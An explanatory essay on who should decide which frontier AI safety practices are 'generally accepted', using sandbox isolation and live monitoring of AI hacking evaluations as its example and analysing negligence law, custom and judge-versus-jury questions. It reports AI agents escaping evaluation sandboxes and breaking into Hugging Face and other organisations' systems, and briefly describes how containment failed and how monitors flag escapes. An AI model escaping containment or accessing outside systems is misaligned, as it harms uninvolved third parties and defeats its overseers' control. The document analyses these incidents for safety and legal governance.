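# Who should decide which frontier AI safety practices count as generally accepted, and what expertise that takes

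## What it means to call a safety practice generally accepted

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train these models, and each takes measures to stop them from causing harm. A safety practice is one of these measures, such as guarding a model's files against theft or testing the model for dangerous abilities before release. A practice is generally accepted when a recognised body or community treats it as what a competent developer does. Accountants and engineers have used labels like this for generations. In frontier AI, whether a developer followed accepted practice increasingly matters in laws, contracts and lawsuits, but no body has settled authority to say what the accepted practices are.

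Three related terms differ in meaning from "generally accepted". Custom is what firms in an industry usually do, whether or not it is good enough. A technical standard is a written specification or procedure issued by a standards organisation, and it may describe something that few firms yet do. Reasonable care, the usual test of negligence, is the care that a sensible person or firm would take in the circumstances. A firm can follow custom and still be careless, as an American court held in 1932 in the *T.J. Hooper*, which concerned tugboats without working radios.

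### The example: testing whether an AI agent can hack

The example throughout is the practice of isolating AI agents from the internet and monitoring them live while testing their hacking ability. An AI agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a command line. Developers test how well their agents can break into computers to help decide which safeguards a released model needs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a common form of the test, the capture-the-flag challenge. The model is given a fictional scenario and told to break into another machine and retrieve secret information hidden there. Because the developer wants to measure the model's full ability, it switches off the safeguards that ship with the public version, so a capable model attacks with fewer restraints than usual, often over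 thousands of runs.

Isolation means running the agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no route to the outside network. Live monitoring means that a program, often another AI model, follows the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run and can stop it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes both in detail, as "best practices" for every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the sandbox has no internet access and connects only to the model itself. Testers verify this before every evaluation. They also have the model try to escape, under close human supervision, before the real test begins. If a run leaves its permitted scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

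Anthropic wrote these rules after OpenAI's models and its own gained access to other organisations' systems during evaluations. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a sandbox during a hacking evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found six in which a Claude model had reached the internet. Across those six runs, the models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations unconnected to the tests.

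### Three questions inside one

Someone who asks whether a safety practice is generally accepted may want to know whether developers follow it, which is a fact about conduct. They may want to know whether it works, which is a technical fact. Or they may want to know whether the remaining risk is acceptable at this cost, which is a value judgement. People often treat these as one question, which does little harm for many everyday practices because the answers agree, but the answers differ for the hacking tests.

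In their conduct before July 2026, the two companies followed the half of the practice that keeps models offline but mostly left out live monitoring. Anthropic reports that most of its hacking evaluations had no internet connection, and OpenAI had built controls to keep its agents offline. Anthropic acknowledges that it watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it already monitored many training runs, and most internal use of coding agents, by reading the models' chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out as it works. It did not run those monitors on the evaluations that went wrong. If two firms can make a custom, their custom changed in about six weeks, by the end of August. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for every training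 run or evaluation in which a model about as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, or more so, uses tools, and Anthropic now follows the rules it sets for partners.

It can be hard to establish even what a firm does. In the Anthropic incidents, the company and its testing partner, Irregular, both believed that the test environments were offline, and the prompt described them to the model as offline, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anyone surveying company policy in June would have counted these tests as isolated.

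General acceptance of isolation doesn't show that it works, and isolation alone has a poor record. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, but the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws in an internal software service that they could reach from inside it. At Anthropic, the models could get out without that skill because the way out was already open.

The evidence for live monitoring is better, though nearly all of it comes from the company that built the monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its new system. In the replay, the system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Replaying a known attack is an easy test because the builders know what to look for. A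 case from September is stronger evidence. A model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

However, an alert is only useful if someone acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool picked up suspicious agent activity on June 27, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI has since tightened the rule, so that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On this evidence, the practice that works is monitoring together with a duty to halt, and a description that omits the duty describes a weaker practice.

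Even people who agreed on the odds of an escape could disagree about whether to run the test. Real attackers have the internet, so a sealed test may understate what a model could do in their hands, and a developer that relied on it might release the model with too few safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in one of its own hacking tests, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. The Institute presumably knew about the practice of sealing tests. Anthropic has asked for a broader conversation about how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks, and its rules for partners allow for exceptions. OpenAI says that its stricter controls have also brought significant expense and delay to its research. Outsiders often bear the risk that remains. Anthropic reached two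 of the three organisations that its models had broken into, and neither had noticed. No measurement can settle how much of that risk a developer may impose on strangers for the sake of a better test.

In June 2026, isolation was usual but proved inadequate by itself. Live monitoring was unusual in these tests, though it would probably have helped. One witness could therefore have truthfully testified that isolation was accepted practice, and another that it was not good enough. Each question also requires its own kind of expertise. An engineer who can explain why a sandbox failed, for example, has no special authority on what risk Hugging Face should have had to bear.

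### Why the label matters in law

California wrote the idea into law in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The act's main duties apply to a "large frontier developer". The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines this as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and that had revenues, together with its affiliates, above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must write, implement, comply with and publish a "frontier AI framework" on how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

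The clause requires the company to describe its approach to incorporating standards and best practices, but does not oblige it to adopt any particular one. *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, interprets the Act as a step back from direct mandates on operations towards transparency and reporting.

The Act also does not settle who determines that a practice is a consensus one. It defines "frontier model" and "catastrophic risk" but not "industry-consensus best practices", and it assigns no body to identify them. The California Department of Technology has the closest role. According to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, so that they reflect, among other things, "widely accepted"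 standards. It has no similar task for safety practices. The legislature did use the label once, in its findings, where it called the creation, use and publication of safety frameworks "an industry best practice" that the major developers had established voluntarily. The same sentence complained that not all developers reported consistently. On that usage, a practice can be a best practice before every developer follows it properly.

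So each developer initially decides for itself which practices count. A company that then breaks its own framework, or makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. The Act also leaves duties under other laws in place, so an injured person could still sue for negligence, and the lawyers would then argue over what careful developers do. The same argument may arise over contracts. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* advises businesses to review their agreements with AI developers for emerging safety and reporting obligations.

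The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a federal law should let agencies start a formal process for setting standards, drawing on best practices that emerge from industry commitments, and require companies to meet those standards.

Isolation with live monitoring is a possible example of an industry-consensus best practice today, and several bodies wrote down versions of it in the autumn of 2026. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports OpenAI's guidelines of September 29 for one stage of training, which include hardened sandboxes and live monitoring that can pause a run. On October 16 three US agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published ten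 voluntary practices for training and evaluating AI agents. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these call for strict lists of permitted network destinations, which agents may reach only through a monitored gateway. By November 18, OpenAI held in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that frontier training should have no live internet access.

These documents agree on restricting the network and watching the agents, but not on cutting off internet access entirely. Anthropic allows exceptions in evaluations, the federal agencies accept a guarded gateway, and OpenAI's firmest statement is about training. Whether a practice counts as generally accepted may therefore depend a good deal on how a lawyer words the question. The federal practices also leave the value judgement largely with the developer, since a developer should start or resume a run only when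 its own leadership is satisfied.

### Who might decide

In many American negligence trials, juries already decide whether a defendant took reasonable care. Judges rule on which experts may testify, and can withdraw an issue from the jury when the evidence supports only one answer. Standards committees bring specialists together to negotiate the text of technical standards. A company-run authority may soon join them. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a standards body without government oversight by early 2027. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that it would be modelled on the self-regulator for American brokers. Expert panels review the evidence on a question and give a collective judgement. Government agencies can issue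 binding rules where a legislature has given them the power, and otherwise publish guidance, as NIST and its partners did. Licensed auditors would examine developers one at a time, and California law calls those that the state designates as qualified "independent verification organisations".

### Why this is harder than bridges or accounts

The same three questions apply to bridges and company accounts. But accountants can consult a rulebook that a standing board maintains, and structural engineers can draw on long experience with many bridges, including some that collapsed publicly.

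There are few frontier AI companies to observe. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an independent evaluator, counted twelve companies with a published policy in December 2025. In a group that small, two or three companies can change what is usual by changing their minds, and one refusal can prevent a consensus. Ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, agreeing to develop and follow common technical standards. Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments had not signed when BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported on it in November 2026.

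Developers also have little experience to draw on. Anthropic ran its first hacking evaluations in February 2025, with a set of 40 challenges, so its record covers less than two years. Models have changed a great deal in that time, and a sandbox that held last year's model may not hold this year's. If a committee took three years to write a standard for sandboxes, the models it was written for would no longer be in testing. The UK institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that capabilities had advanced faster than several of the practices for managing risk. It hopes to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, but says it does not seek to mandate requirements. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, called its own account of emerging practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments* a snapshot.

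Developers also hold most of the evidence. Under SB 53, a company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, and the incident reports it must send to the state are exempt from California's public records law. The company also decides what outside reviewers can see. *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Fortune, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of July 7 to 13 in the Hugging Face incident. The June 27 alert, which bears directly on whether live monitoring works, fell outside those dates, and the public learned of it from OpenAI's report.

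## How negligence law treats what an industry usually does

Suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI over the break-in of July 2026, and OpenAI replied that developers did not usually monitor hacking evaluations live. In an American negligence case, such a custom, if proved, would be evidence in OpenAI's favour, but OpenAI could still lose. Courts generally let either side present evidence of custom, because what firms usually do helps show which precautions are practical and which dangers people in the business know about. Custom doesn't settle whether the defendant took reasonable care, because the usual practice may itself be careless, and a firm may have a good reason to depart from it.

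The usual authority on industry custom in negligence law is *The T.J. Hooper*, a case about tugboats. Lawyers mostly remember one sentence from it, about industries that lag behind. But both judgments are worth reading, because the trial court and the appeal court found the tugs at fault on the same evidence while disagreeing about what the custom was.

### Two courts count the radios

In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, left Virginia for the north, each towing three barges of coal. They passed the Delaware Breakwater around midnight on March 8 in fair weather. The next day they met a gale near Atlantic City, and the last barge in each tow later sank. Four other tugs with similar tows had taken shelter behind the breakwater on the afternoon or evening of March 8. Three of their masters testified, and all three had picked up radio forecasts of strengthening easterly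 winds. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had radios too, but the sets belonged to the masters and did not work properly. No statute required tugs of this kind to carry a receiver, so the case against them depended on whether a careful owner would have supplied one.

Judge Coxe, who tried *The T.J. Hooper* (1931) in the Southern District of New York, relied largely on custom. He found that coastwise tugs used radio so widely "as to amount almost to a universal practice". One master had put the figure at 90 per cent. On that finding, the owner had done less than was usual in the trade.

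The owner appealed and lost again, but the Second Circuit made nearly the opposite finding about custom. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand wrote that it was "not fair to say" that coastwise carriers had a general custom of equipping their tugs with radios, since only one line did so. The findings differed because Coxe counted tugs with a radio on board, whoever had paid for it, while Hand counted owners who supplied one. A court asking whether AI developers "monitor their evaluations" would face a similar choice, such as whether to count every company that owns a monitor or only those that switch it on for the tests in question.

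Hand then had to explain why the owner was liable if most owners did the same. He conceded that reasonable prudence is usually just common prudence, but said that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices, so courts must ultimately decide what prudence requires. He also pointed out that a suitable set cost little and worked reasonably well if maintained, and that the government broadcast forecasts twice a day. A tug towing half a mile of heavy barges could hardly manoeuvre in a storm, and its master had no other way to learn that one was coming.

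Hand didn't need his point about lagging industries to decide the case. He found "no custom at all" about receivers, because some tugs had them and some did not, so he could hold that those who thought the device necessary "were right, and the others too slack". This narrower reasoning may matter more for frontier AI. In June 2026 OpenAI was already monitoring many of its training runs, and Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations in real time. An injured party could point to the careful part of the industry, or of the defendant's own business, without having to argue that the whole industry was backward.

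The judgment has weaknesses that would recur in an AI case. Hand described the masters who took shelter as impartial experts who had acted on their own opinion. But one of them admitted at trial that he had been considerably influenced by seeing two tugs go in ahead of him, and another had seen three. The four tugs behind the breakwater were therefore weaker evidence than four independent judgements. Hand also wrote in 1932 that an adequate radio was "now" available at small cost, although the voyage was in 1928. Coxe had at least found that radio was no novelty in March 1928, but Hand's wording shows how easily hindsight can affect a judgment.

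### Putting the risk into figures

If custom doesn't decide the case, the court needs some other way to judge a precaution. Hand suggested one fifteen years later in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which also involved a barge. The *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the man responsible for her had been ashore for 21 hours. Hand had to decide whether her owner should have kept someone aboard, and he set out the question as algebra. Let *B* be the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident and *L* the size of the loss if it happens. The owner owes the precaution if

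B < P × L

In the running example, with invented figures, live monitoring of a year's hacking evaluations costs a developer $2 million, and an escape that does serious damage would cost outsiders $500 million. If the chance of such an escape during the year is 0.1%, the expected loss is 0.001 × $500 million, or $0.5 million. That is less than the monitoring costs, so on this test a developer that leaves it out is not negligent. If the chance is 5%, the expected loss is $25 million and leaving it out is plainly negligent. The break-even probability is $2 million divided by $500 million, or 0.4%. The outcome depends on whether the true probability is above or below 0.4%, and competent experts would disagree about that probability.

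The two sides' experts might disagree even if they share the same view of the technology. If both accept a one in 100,000 chance of a damaging escape on each run, and treat the runs as independent, the chance of at least one such escape is about 0.1% over 100 runs and about 5% over 5,000. The two figures in the example can therefore come from the same estimate, applied to a small testing programme and a large one. Independence is a doubtful assumption, because one misconfigured network can expose every run that uses it.

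In Anthropic's review, which offers a rare public count, six of 141,006 runs reached the internet, or roughly one in 23,500. An injured party's expert might start from that rate and argue that newer models are better at reaching the internet. The developer's expert would answer that reaching the internet is a long way from doing $500 million of damage. Both points are fair, but a jury could not work out the probability of that damage from either.

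The calculation should also count only the harm that the precaution would have prevented. If monitoring stops half of all damaging escapes, it is worth half as much, and the break-even probability doubles to 0.8%. Monitoring may not stop every such escape, because staff can see an alert and carry on. OpenAI staff saw one on June 27 and decided that it did not require them to stop the evaluation.

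*B* is no easier to estimate. Sealing a test off from the internet may cost little in equipment, but it may also make the test less realistic. The developer may then release a model with too few safeguards, which puts part of the burden on the public. The formula also treats a dollar saved by the developer as equal to a dollar lost by a stranger. Some people will object that a company should take extra care before exposing people to risk from tests that don't benefit them, and a better estimate of *P* won't resolve that objection.

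Hand himself put no numbers into his formula, and trial judges usually tell jurors to consider what a reasonably careful person would do, without mentioning the formula. It is mainly useful for identifying which disagreement decides the case. When the disagreement is about *P*, the probability of harm, *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, published in AI Frontiers, raises a concern that has some force: courts may lack the knowledge and resources to set clear standards while safety practices are still changing.

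### When a profession's practice sets the standard

This largely doesn't apply to doctors. In a traditional American malpractice case, the patient must show that the doctor departed from what the profession does, and usually has to call another doctor to prove it. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) calls this standard "customary care". Courts applying it judge practitioners by what their profession actually does, rather than by what it should do, as they would under the ordinary standard of reasonable care. If a field has several schools of thought, a practitioner who follows a minority school has taken due care, however strongly the others disapprove.

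English law's test for medical negligence comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam suffered hip fractures during electroconvulsive therapy at a hospital that had given him no muscle relaxant and had barely restrained him. Doctors disagreed about both precautions, partly because relaxants carried a small risk of death and some doctors thought restraint made fractures more likely. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors skilled in that treatment accepts as proper, even if another body of doctors takes the opposite view. The jury found for the hospital.

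*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) limited this. A two-year-old boy with breathing trouble suffered a cardiac arrest and brain damage after a doctor failed to come when a nurse called her. The doctor said she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come, so the court had to decide whether not doing so would have been negligent, and the expert witnesses disagreed. The House of Lords found for the hospital, but held that a judge may reject a body of professional opinion that has no logical basis, in particular where the experts have not properly weighed the risks against the benefits. The Lords expected such cases to be rare.

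The Supreme Court of Washington State went much further in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling had lost most of her field of vision to glaucoma by the age of 32. Her eye doctors had not tested the pressure in her eyes until it was too late. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The court still held the doctors negligent, without leaving the question to a jury, and quoted Hand's passage from *The T.J. Hooper*. The test was cheap and harmless, and the loss of vision was grave and permanent. In Hand's terms, *P* was tiny, but *B* was small enough that the doctors should have tested anyway. The court gave no weight to the cost of following up false alarms, which can be the larger part of the burden when doctors screen many healthy people. The legislature passed a statute the next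 year meant to restore the professional standard, and courts elsewhere have rarely followed the decision.

The choice among these tests could decide a case brought on the facts of June 2026. Under *Bolam*, a developer would need witnesses from a responsible body of developers who would have run the evaluation offline and read a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic generally worked that way, so the witnesses would not be hard to find. Under *Bolitho*, the injured party could argue that the practice was illogical. OpenAI was already reading its models' reasoning during many training runs, and a judge could ask why it made sense to leave out evaluations, where developers deliberately switch safeguards off. A court that followed *Helling* could hold, without finding the practice illogical, that monitoring was a small burden compared with the possible harm and that every developer should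 have been doing it. False alarms would also matter, since each one may stop a legitimate test.

### Are AI developers a profession?

Choi argues that customary care may suit AI developers better than the ordinary test. His main reason is that their practices are changing fast and vary between companies and uses, so a court would struggle to identify a single reasonable way to build a model. He points to software, where long efforts to define reasonable development practice have produced rival factions and little evidence that any one approach is safer. Customary care would leave developers room to show that different methods work. It would also bring practices into the open by making AI experts state in court what they understand the custom to be. Developers would still be liable for conduct that is obviously unacceptable even without expert testimony.

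Choi notes that courts often dismiss negligence claims for purely financial loss, but that this bar does not apply to professional malpractice. A developer that asked for the deference courts give doctors might therefore lose a useful defence, since much of the damage from a hacking incident is likely to be financial. It is doubtful, though, how far someone who was not the developer's client could benefit from the exception.

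Hurwitz and Lu (2026) observe in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* that the professional standard mostly applies to members of self-regulating professions, which is a reason to resist the analogy. A negligent doctor can face a licensing board as well as a lawsuit. Computer science has no comparable licence, so a court that deferred to its customs would weaken the check that lawsuits provide when no licensing board provides another. An American federal court was also sceptical in 1979, when it declined in *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* to recognise a tort of "computer malpractice", finding that technical complexity alone did not justify one. However, the customer in that case wanted the new tort to hold the supplier to a stricter duty.

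Licensing can't be the whole answer, as Hurwitz and Lu show with the representatives whom medical device companies send into operating theatres. These representatives are not licensed doctors, so it is hard to justify judging them by professional custom. But they are there because they know more about the device than the surgeon does, and that makes a lay person's sense of what is careful an awkward standard for their conduct. AI engineers are in much the same position.

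The argument for deferring to custom also depends on who gets hurt. Doctors treat patients who came for help, and medical custom comes from thousands of doctors who see how their own patients fare. A hacking evaluation may injure a company that has never heard of the test. If developers collectively adopt a lenient practice, they keep the savings and outsiders bear much of the loss, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the practice is sensible. The argument for deference is stronger when a developer's customer is complaining, because the two could at least have bargained over precautions.

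Another difficulty is that Choi recommends customary care for fields that cannot agree, yet he expects that AI developers may reach consensus more easily than software engineers did, since the community is small and the leading models rely on similar methods. The ordinary test looks workable for the hacking tests, where several bodies had written down overlapping precautions by the autumn of 2026. A court can still make experts explain their practices under oath without calling them a profession.

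### What scholars expect courts to do

Two years before the Hugging Face incident, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) described a hypothetical company that asks its model to write a computer worm to test the model's abilities. The worm escapes through a flaw in the containment and damages machines around the world. According to the paper, existing negligence law could plausibly make the company pay, and courts generally treat a failure to follow safety-oriented standards, customs and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. Compliance with regulation usually helps less, since courts treat it as necessary but not sufficient unless a legislature has provided otherwise.

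A RAND report that Ramakrishnan wrote with Smith and Downey sets a more demanding benchmark. According to the summary in *AI Liability* (2024), developers face greater exposure if they do not use "industry-leading safety practices". A developer could follow industry custom, matching nearly all its rivals, and still fall short of what the best firm does. Hand's remark about slack tug owners also supports holding firms to more than custom. Choi sets a lower standard, and would not expect a reasonable developer to adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet well established in practice. In June 2026 live monitoring was somewhere between cutting-edge and well established, since it was familiar from training but unusual in hacking tests.

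Hurwitz and Lu base their prediction on a survey of reported cases about older technologies. They found that complying with a standard almost never wins a case outright, and that a breach is rarely enough by itself to establish liability. The parties often dispute whether the jury should hear about the standard at all. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, which arose from a crash involving the company's driver-assistance system, the plaintiffs tried to keep out an engineering standard that classifies levels of driving automation. The judge let Tesla use it, and the jury still ordered the company to pay more than $240 million. The verdict doesn't show what the jurors made of the standard, but having it in evidence did not protect Tesla from liability. Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to treat AI standards the same way, with experts using them as a basis for testimony and to argue about which precautions were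 feasible. The survey deserves some caution because it covers a fairly small set of cases, and Hurwitz and Lu disclose that they researched and drafted it with ChatGPT.

Their survey also distinguishes two uses of a standard that appears after the accident. Such a standard may be good evidence that a precaution was feasible, even if it is poor evidence of what a careful firm should have known at the time. The ten practices that American agencies published in October 2026 could therefore be used to show feasibility in a case about what happened in July. The federal rules of evidence make a similar distinction for a defendant's own later improvements. Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's later monitoring rules to prove that OpenAI had been negligent, but if OpenAI denied that monitoring was feasible, a judge could admit the rules to show that it was.

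All of these predictions rest on analogy. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that courts have only begun to hear the first major batch of suits about general-purpose models, over harms such as suicides allegedly induced by chatbots. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that most viable claims settle, and that a final judgment can take years or decades. Developers may therefore have stopped using the sandboxes of 2026 by the time a court rules on them.

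### A custom made by a few rivals

One might conclude that custom should count for almost nothing in frontier AI. Only twelve companies had published a safety policy by the end of 2025. They compete, and van der Merwe and colleagues warn that one company's irresponsible practices can weaken its rivals' incentive to be careful. Hurwitz and Lu add that custom is valuable largely because it stores up what an industry has learned over time, and a new industry has had little time to learn. (They credit this idea to *The T.J. Hooper* and quote a phrase about "collective and cumulative learning", but the phrase is not in Hand's opinion. The argument is sound enough without him.)

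This is a good reason to discount custom when a developer relies on it as a defence. If few firms monitor their tests, that may only mean that monitoring is expensive and the losses would fall on someone else. The reason is much weaker when an injured party relies on custom. A company that adopts a costly precaution its rivals don't has shown that the precaution is possible, and that someone with money at stake thought it worth paying for. One firm can be enough to show this, as one line of tugs was for Hand. So the claim that a handful of competitors can't make a meaningful custom is about half right, because the precautions they take can prove a good deal even though their shared omissions prove little.

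Even the precautions deserve somewhat less weight as evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI both tightened their monitoring within weeks of the same incident, and each could see what the other was doing, as the tug masters at the breakwater could. The press and legislators were also watching, so the two companies' decisions are not independent evidence of what works. A precaution that the richest developers can afford may also be a heavier burden for a smaller one. A court would do better to ask why each company adopted the practice, and what it cost, than to count how many did.

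Firms may also respond by adopting fewer safety practices, or at least by writing less down. Courts can treat a company's departure from its own safety policy as evidence of negligence, and California now requires large developers to publish such policies. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis of liability for these models but warns that the prospect of liability may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. For example, if a developer studies live monitoring and finds that it works, the study is evidence against the developer whenever it later runs a test without monitoring.

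## Judge or jury: who decides in court

In an ordinary American negligence trial, the judge decides questions of law and the jury decides questions of fact. Usually neither has any training in machine learning. Whether a developer took reasonable care is partly a question of fact, about what it did, and partly a judgement about how companies ought to behave. American courts generally leave both parts to the jury. In a negligence trial over the hacking tests, the jurors would therefore have to decide what developers do, whether it works and how much risk a developer may impose on strangers.

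### How a case moves between judge and jury

Suppose again that Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, this time in a California state court. OpenAI would probably first ask the judge to dismiss the claim before anyone had produced evidence. At this stage the judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they amount to a legal claim. Much depends on whether the defendant owed a duty of care to someone in the plaintiff's position, a question judges decide for whole classes of people. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses near Los Angeles lost trade after a leak at a gas storage site drove thousands of residents from their homes. The California Supreme Court held that the gas company owed the businesses no duty to guard against purely financial loss, so their claims never reached a jury. OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face's losses were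 also financial. Hugging Face would reply that the agents had broken into its own servers, whereas the leak had not damaged the businesses' property.

If the claim survives, each side obtains documents from the other and questions its witnesses under oath. OpenAI can then ask for summary judgment, a ruling that the case needs no trial. The judge reads the evidence and decides whether a reasonable jury could find for Hugging Face, but isn't supposed to choose between credible witnesses. If one qualified expert testifies that a careful developer would have monitored its tests live in June 2026, and another testifies the opposite, the jury normally has to decide. The judge can therefore end the case by ruling one of the experts unfit to testify.

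At trial the judge tells the jurors what the law is. California's standard instruction on custom takes the same line as *The T.J. Hooper*. At least nine of the twelve jurors must then agree on a verdict. (A federal civil jury can have as few as six members, but they must be unanimous unless the parties agree otherwise.)

The jurors may only have to mark on the verdict form whether OpenAI was negligent, without explaining why. A "yes" won't show whether they thought the sandbox was too weak, blamed staff for dismissing an alert, or believed the company should never have run the test. The judge can order a new trial, or overrule a verdict that no reasonable jury could have reached. If the verdict stands, it binds only these two companies, and another jury could reach the opposite conclusion about an identical sandbox.

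### Holmes and Cardozo at the railway crossing

Oliver Wendell Holmes thought judges should end such inconsistency. In *The Common Law* (1881) he argued that a judge who had tried many similar accident cases would know the community's idea of care better than an average jury, and should eventually state it as a rule.

Holmes set a standard of care for drivers in the US Supreme Court case *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927). Nathan Goodman had driven his truck on to a level crossing, where a train travelling at least 60 miles an hour killed him. A building had blocked his view of the line until he was about 20 feet from the rails. His widow won before a jury, but Holmes reversed the judgment. He held that a driver who can't otherwise be sure that no train is dangerously near must stop and get out to look. He conceded that juries generally decide what due care requires, but said that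 a clear standard "should be laid down once for all by the Courts".

The rule lasted seven years in that form. In *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* (1934), a truck driver had stopped at a crossing in Springfield, Illinois, where a line of parked boxcars hid the main track. He looked and listened, heard nothing and drove slowly on, and a passenger train hit him. The trial judge ruled for the railway without letting the jury decide. Justice Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the Supreme Court, sent the case back. He pointed out that drivers rarely got out at crossings and that doing so might not help, because a train that had been out of sight could reach the crossing by the time the driver was back at the wheel and moving. Cardozo urged particular caution where judges had "no background of experience out of which the standards have emerged".

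For frontier AI, Cardozo has the much stronger argument at present. Suppose a judge had announced in August 2026 that every developer must cut its hacking tests off from the internet. The rule would have looked obvious, but by the end of October it would have conflicted with the federal agencies' advice, which accepts a monitored gateway, and with Anthropic's rules, which allow exceptions. A developer might also have taken it as permission to seal a sandbox and leave it unwatched. Holmes got his rule wrong even for railway crossings, which changed slowly and had already produced many lawsuits. His argument depends on judges learning from a series of similar cases, and no judge has yet tried even a few about escaped agents.

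If courts left everything to juries, developers would learn little in advance about what the law requires of them. Judges can give them more notice by ruling on the clearest failures. For example, a court might hold that a developer is negligent as a matter of law if nobody is on duty to receive its most severe alerts. That rule should stay useful longer than one about network connections, because it doesn't depend on how anyone builds a sandbox. But it also settles less, since the jury would still decide how quickly the person on duty must act, and on how much evidence.

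### Are judges better equipped?

Holmes's argument rests partly on competence, and American courts have twice had to consider directly whether a judge would do a jury's work better. In *Markman v. Westview Instruments* (1996), the US Supreme Court gave judges the task of deciding what the terms in a patent mean. Herbert Markman had patented a system that used bar codes to track clothes through a dry cleaner's. Westview's rival system tracked invoices and cash, but not clothes, and the dispute was over what "inventory" meant in the patent. The jury found that Westview had infringed. The trial judge overturned the verdict because he concluded that "inventory" had to include the clothes themselves.

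The Supreme Court agreed that interpreting a patent was the judge's job. History gave no clear answer, so Justice David Souter asked who would do the work better. He wrote that interpreting documents is something judges are "likely to do better than jurors unburdened by training in exegesis". He also wanted a patent to mean the same thing in every court, since it may come up in many lawsuits. Once the judge has interpreted the patent, the jury still decides whether the rival product matches it.

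The reasoning in *Markman* also applies to part of a frontier AI case. Judges would normally interpret a statute such as SB 53, and would often interpret a contract that required an evaluator to work in "isolation", though a jury may have to resolve conflicting evidence about what the parties meant. But *Markman* depends on a judge's skill with documents. That skill is no reason to think a judge understands sandboxes better than a juror does, and a juror who works in network security might understand them much better.

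A broader argument is that some civil cases are too complex for any jury. The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution preserves jury trial in federal civil suits at common law, which in practice mostly means claims for money. In a footnote to *Ross v. Bernhard* (1970), the Supreme Court listed "the practical abilities and limitations of juries" among the factors relevant to this right. Several defendants in very large cases used the phrase to argue that their cases were too complex for a jury.

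Two federal appeal courts then disagreed. *In re U.S. Financial Securities Litigation* (1979) combined many suits over the collapse of a property company. The trial judge expected a trial of about two years and more than 100,000 pages of evidence, and he struck out the demands for a jury. The Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California, restored them. It found no exception for complex cases in the amendment and rejected the assumption that ordinary people could not follow a complicated case that competent lawyers had presented properly.

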